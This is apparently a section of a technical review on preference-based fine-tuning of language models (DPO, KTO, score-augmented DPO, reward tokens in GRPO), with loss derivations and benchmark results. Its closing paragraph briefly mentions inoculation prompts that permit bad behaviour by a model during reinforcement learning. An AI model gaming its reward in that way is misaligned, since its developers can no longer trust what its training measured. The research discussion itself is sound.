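Each DPO update raises the probability of the chosen answer and lowers that of the rejected one. The update is scaled by a weight between 0 and 1, which is largest for pairs that the model ranks in the wrong order. Rafailov and colleagues found that the model could degenerate without this weight.

The DPO loss depends only on how the probabilities of the chosen and rejected answers change relative to each other. With β = 0.1, it falls from 0.69 to 0.63 if the chosen answer becomes twice as likely and the rejected one half as likely. It falls by the same amount if the chosen answer becomes half as likely and the rejected one an eighth as likely. Both answers then lose probability, and the loss does not determine which text gains it. The next-token loss used in conditional training, by contrast,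 always specifies the text that should become more likely.

DPO also favours preferred answers more strongly than conditioning on a label does. Suppose a prompt has two answers, A and B, that are equally likely under the reference model, and A wins 60 per cent of their comparisons. A perfect conditional learner conditioned on "good" would produce A 60 per cent of the time, a ratio of 1.5 to 1. At the DPO optimum the ratio is 1.5 to the power 1/β, which is about 58 to 1 for β = 0.1. Guidance with w = 10 would give the conditional model the same ratio, so part of DPO's advantage over plain conditioning may come from this stronger selection.

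### The KTO loss

DPO needs pairs of answers, whereas KTO needs only a yes-or-no judgement of each answer, the same information that a good or bad token carries. Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *KTO*, derived the loss from prospect theory, Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky's account of how people judge gains and losses against a reference point. With r = log [ pθ(answer) / p₀(answer) ], the loss is

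λ × [ 1 − σ( β (r − z₀) ) ] for a good answer

λ × [ 1 − σ( β (z₀ − r) ) ] for a bad answer

The reference point z₀ is an estimate of the KL divergence between the trained model and the reference model, which KTO computes by pairing prompts with answers to other prompts in the same batch. If training raised a good answer's probability only by making all such text more likely, z₀ would rise too and the loss would hardly fall. The weight λ can differ between good and bad answers. With ten bad answers for every good one, Ethayarajh and colleagues recommend making λ 10 to 15 times larger for the good ones.

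KTO largely ignores answers whose probabilities have moved far from the reference point. An update's strength is proportional to σ(u) × (1 − σ(u)), where u = β(r − z₀). This is 0.25 at u = 0 but only 0.007 at u = −5. An answer labeled good at u = −5 may be mislabeled, in which case ignoring it is better, but it may also be correct and hard to learn. DPO would give a pair misranked by the same margin a weight of 0.99.

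Both losses work with the same stored data as conditional fine-tuning. KTO is the basis for later methods, including *MR-Align* (2025), which aims to make reasoning models more factual.

### The KTO study's conditional baseline

Ethayarajh and colleagues made the most direct comparison between conditional fine-tuning and preference losses. Their conditional baseline used a good and a bad token. They compared it with three other methods:

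- DPO.
- SLiC, which combines the next-token loss with a penalty when the preferred answer is not sufficiently more likely than the rejected one.
- An offline version of PPO, which learned from stored answers with a reward of +1 for preferred and −1 for rejected ones.

The experiments used Pythia models with 1.4, 2.8, 6.9 and 12 billion parameters and Llama models with 7, 13 and 30 billion. The training data combined Anthropic's HH conversations, Open Assistant and SHP, another set of human preferences. GPT-4 then compared each model's answers with preferred answers from the datasets, many of them written by people, and judged helpfulness, harmlessness and conciseness.

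DPO and offline PPO matched or beat conditional fine-tuning and SLiC at every size, but the difference was statistically significant only for the two largest Llama models. Only DPO and offline PPO won at least half of their comparisons, and only at those two sizes. No method improved much on ordinary fine-tuning in models of up to 7 billion parameters, so the results at those sizes can't show which method is better. At 30 billion parameters, DPO clearly beat offline PPO.

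The good and bad tokens contained the same information as the +1 and −1 rewards, so the gap between conditional fine-tuning and offline PPO must come from how the methods use the labels. Unlike conditional fine-tuning, offline PPO lowers the probability of rejected answers, but this can't fully explain the gap because SLiC does it too. DPO and offline PPO also measure each change against a reference model, whereas SLiC's penalty does not.

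In a second round of tests with the same judge, KTO after ordinary fine-tuning was competitive with DPO at all model sizes. The evidence that KTO beats conditional fine-tuning is therefore indirect, though it probably does for the largest models. Another experiment suggests that KTO needs bad answers in its training data. With good answers alone, it averaged 31.1 or 29.6 over six benchmarks, depending on β, compared with 29.7 for ordinary fine-tuning.

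#### What the baseline leaves open

The comparison tested one simple form of conditional training. A "good" token meant only that an answer had won one comparison, so the selection was weak, as the four-answer calculation for Chain of Hindsight showed. The labels compared answers to the same prompt, so hard prompts did not end up with only bad labels. The team did not use graded rewards, written labels or guidance, and did not sample new answers from the improving model the way Quark does.

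The training settings may also have favoured DPO. The team used DPO's learning rate for every method by default, but found that KTO worked best with a rate 2 to 10 times higher. Conditional fine-tuning has to teach the model what its tokens mean, so it may need a higher rate as well.

GPT-4 was also an imperfect judge. In a separate test of DPO and KTO with Mistral 7B, human raters agreed with GPT-4 on only about two thirds of individual comparisons. They preferred KTO's answers to those in the dataset 72.9 per cent of the time and DPO's 62.1 per cent of the time, a larger gap than in GPT-4's ratings. No human raters judged the conditional models.

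The study is good evidence against using a plain good-or-bad token on stored preference data when DPO or KTO is available and the model is large enough. It leaves open whether better labels, or labels combined with these losses, would improve the results.

### One preference pair becomes two

Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Reward-Augmented Data Enhances Direct Preference Alignment of LLMs*, combined the two approaches by adding a target score to the prompt and then applying DPO. Suppose a judge gives one answer 9 out of 10 and another 8. Plain DPO lowers the probability of the second answer although it is nearly as good. If a different pair has scores of 1 and 0, plain DPO raises the probability of the answer that scored 1. Their method replaces each pair with two:

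| Instruction in the prompt | Chosen answer | Rejected answer |
|---|---|---|
| Generate responses of score 9 | The answer that scored 9 | The answer that scored 8 |
| Generate responses of score 8 | The answer that scored 8 | The answer that scored 9 |

The reward for an answer is −(requested score − actual score)², so an answer whose score matches the request gets the highest reward. After training, the user asks for a score of 10.

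This gives the model a much stronger incentive to use the label than the next-token loss does. With ordinary conditional training, a model that ignores the label does nearly as well as one that uses it. Here, a model that ignores the label can't get its average loss on these two pairs below 0.69, because any preference that lowers the loss on one pair raises it by at least as much on the other.

Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned five instruction-following models on UltraFeedback, a dataset in which GPT-4 scored the answers from 1 to 10. The table shows results for two of these models on Arena-Hard and on AlpacaEval 2.0, the latter corrected for answer length. Both benchmarks use strong language models as judges.

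| Training | Qwen2-7B, AlpacaEval | Qwen2-7B, Arena-Hard | Gemma-2-9B, AlpacaEval | Gemma-2-9B, Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20.93 | 24.3 | 49.20 | 42.8 |
| Plain DPO | 21.46 | 21.9 | 50.70 | 35.8 |
| DPO with scores | 31.17 | 30.1 | 59.27 | 43.9 |
| DPO with scores, half the data | 29.56 | 26.9 | 53.12 | 41.3 |

The last row uses half of the data, doubled to match the number of training pairs in plain DPO. This version still beat plain DPO in every column, so the extra pairs alone don't explain the gain. On six academic benchmarks, the improvement over plain DPO averaged less than one point for four of the models, and Mistral-7B did slightly worse.

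Zhang and colleagues also varied the score they requested from Qwen2-7B. The model trained with scores got 31.17 on AlpacaEval when asked for a 10, 28.66 for an 8 and 25.56 for a 6. The plain DPO model rose from 21.46 to 24.44 when given the same instruction to score 10, so about 3 of the 9.7 points gained may come from the wording of the prompt. Some of the benefit seems to come from the training pairs rather than from asking for a high score, because the model trained with scores did slightly better when asked for a 6 than plain DPO did when asked for a 10. One likely reason is that training with scores keeps good rejected answers probable. On test data, plain DPO substantially lowered the probability of rejected answers that had scored 5 or more, while the version with scores lowered it only slightly.

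The method can work without a judge. In one experiment, the team first trained a model with plain DPO, then scored the same pairs using the reward implied by that model, β log [ pθ(answer) / p₀(answer) ]. They then started again from the original Qwen2-7B, trained it with these scores, and reached 32.61 on AlpacaEval. This approach gets graded labels from ordinary preference data but requires two training runs.

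Zhang and colleagues also report that their method had a higher AlpacaEval win rate than SteerLM when both were trained on UltraFeedback from the same starting model. Together with the KTO study, this result suggests that a label works better with a preference loss than with the next-token loss.

### Reward tokens inside reinforcement learning

Reward tokens can also help GRPO, which learns nothing from a prompt when all the sampled answers get the same reward. If a model succeeds with probability p, the probability that all G answers in a group get the same pass-or-fail reward is

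pᴳ + (1 − p)ᴳ

as *Stable-MM-R1* (2026) sets out. With eight answers, this happens 0.8 per cent of the time if the model succeeds on half of its attempts, but 85 per cent of the time if it succeeds on 98 per cent of them.

In *RC-GRPO*, Zhong, Zhai and colleagues (2026) use tokens to make the answers differ. They first fine-tune a model on successful and failed attempts, with a high-reward token before the successes and a low-reward token before the failures. During reinforcement learning, the program draws one of the two tokens at random for each answer in a group. Suppose the model succeeds 98 per cent of the time with the high token and 10 per cent with the low one, and each token is equally likely. The probability of a useless group then falls from 85 to about 0.9 per cent. After training, the user always supplies the high token.

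The team tested this on the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard, where a model completes tasks by calling software tools over several turns. The reported percentages imply a test set of only 80 tasks.

| First stage | Reinforcement learning | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Successes only, no token | GRPO | 48.75% | 35.00% |
| Successes only, no token | GRPO with reward tokens | 46.25% | 35.00% |
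| Successes and failures, with tokens | GRPO | 73.75% | 46.25% |
| Successes and failures, with tokens | GRPO with reward tokens | 85.00% | 48.75% |

Most of the gain came from the first stage. Qwen solved 20 more tasks with conditional fine-tuning than with filtering, and another nine when the tokens were also used during reinforcement learning. For Llama, the gains were nine and two. A difference of nine tasks out of 80 could be due to chance. The full method also beat several closed models of the time, the best of which scored 61.25 per cent, but Zhong and colleagues had trained their models on successful solutions from the benchmark.

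The varied-groups explanation also has weak support. Late in Qwen's training, the average gap between the best and worst advantage in a group was 3.58 with reward tokens and 3.46 without. In theory, some of the added variation should not help. If all answers with the high token succeed, they get the same positive advantage, and reinforcing all of a model's own samples equally changes nothing on average. The model then mainly learns to fail less often with the low token, and any improvement with the high token has to come through shared parameters.

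To increase variety, *Smaller Models are Natural Explorers for Policy-Level Diversity in GRPO* (2026) changes the model that generates the answers rather than changing the prompt.

### What each method costs

The table compares what the standard versions require during training and what control they leave to the user.

| Method | Extra models in memory | Fresh samples | Pairs of answers | Control at test time |
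|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conditional fine-tuning | None | No | No | Yes, through the label |
| Quark | Reference model and scorer | Yes, in rounds | No | Yes, through the reward token |
| PPO | Reference model, reward model and value network | Yes, throughout | Only for the reward model | No |
| GRPO | Reference model and scorer | Yes, several per prompt | No | No |
| DPO | Reference model | No | Yes | No |
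| KTO | Reference model | No | No | No |
| DPO with scores | Reference model | No | Yes, with scores | Yes, through the requested score |
| GRPO with reward tokens | Reference model and scorer | Yes, several per prompt | No | Possible, through the two tokens |

Sampling is usually the larger source of delay. Ethayarajh and colleagues attribute most of RLHF's slowness to it, and *RePO* (2025) attributes GRPO's heavy use of compute to the several new answers it needs for each prompt. GRPO saves memory by omitting PPO's value network, which Zhong and colleagues say doubles PPO's memory use. The scorer can also be a test script, which takes very little memory.

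DPO's reference model need not stay in memory, because the training answers are fixed and a developer can compute their reference probabilities in advance. KTO also has a version without a reference model. When Ethayarajh and colleagues fine-tuned the 7-billion-parameter model Zephyr on UltraFeedback, this version scored 47.5 per cent on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, compared with 53.5 for standard KTO and 40.0 for DPO. Conditional fine-tuning therefore has only a small memory advantage over preference losses. Conditional training is more useful when a developer wants to steer one model at several quality levels, or to apply labels during pretraining, where none of these studies tested a preference loss.

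### Use by developers

The examples described so far of language model developers using quality labels, Google's control tokens in PaLM 2 and NVIDIA's SteerLM, date from 2023 and 2024. According to Zhang and colleagues, NVIDIA's 2024 technical report on Nemotron-4 also introduced a preference loss that accounts for the difference between two answers' rewards, so the scores affect the loss rather than the prompt.

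None of these documents shows a developer putting quality labels into the post-training data of a current language model. Physical Intelligence's advantage labels and Anthropic's inoculation prompts for Claude are more recent, but the labels are used to control robots, and the prompts permit bad behaviour during reinforcement learning instead of grading answers.
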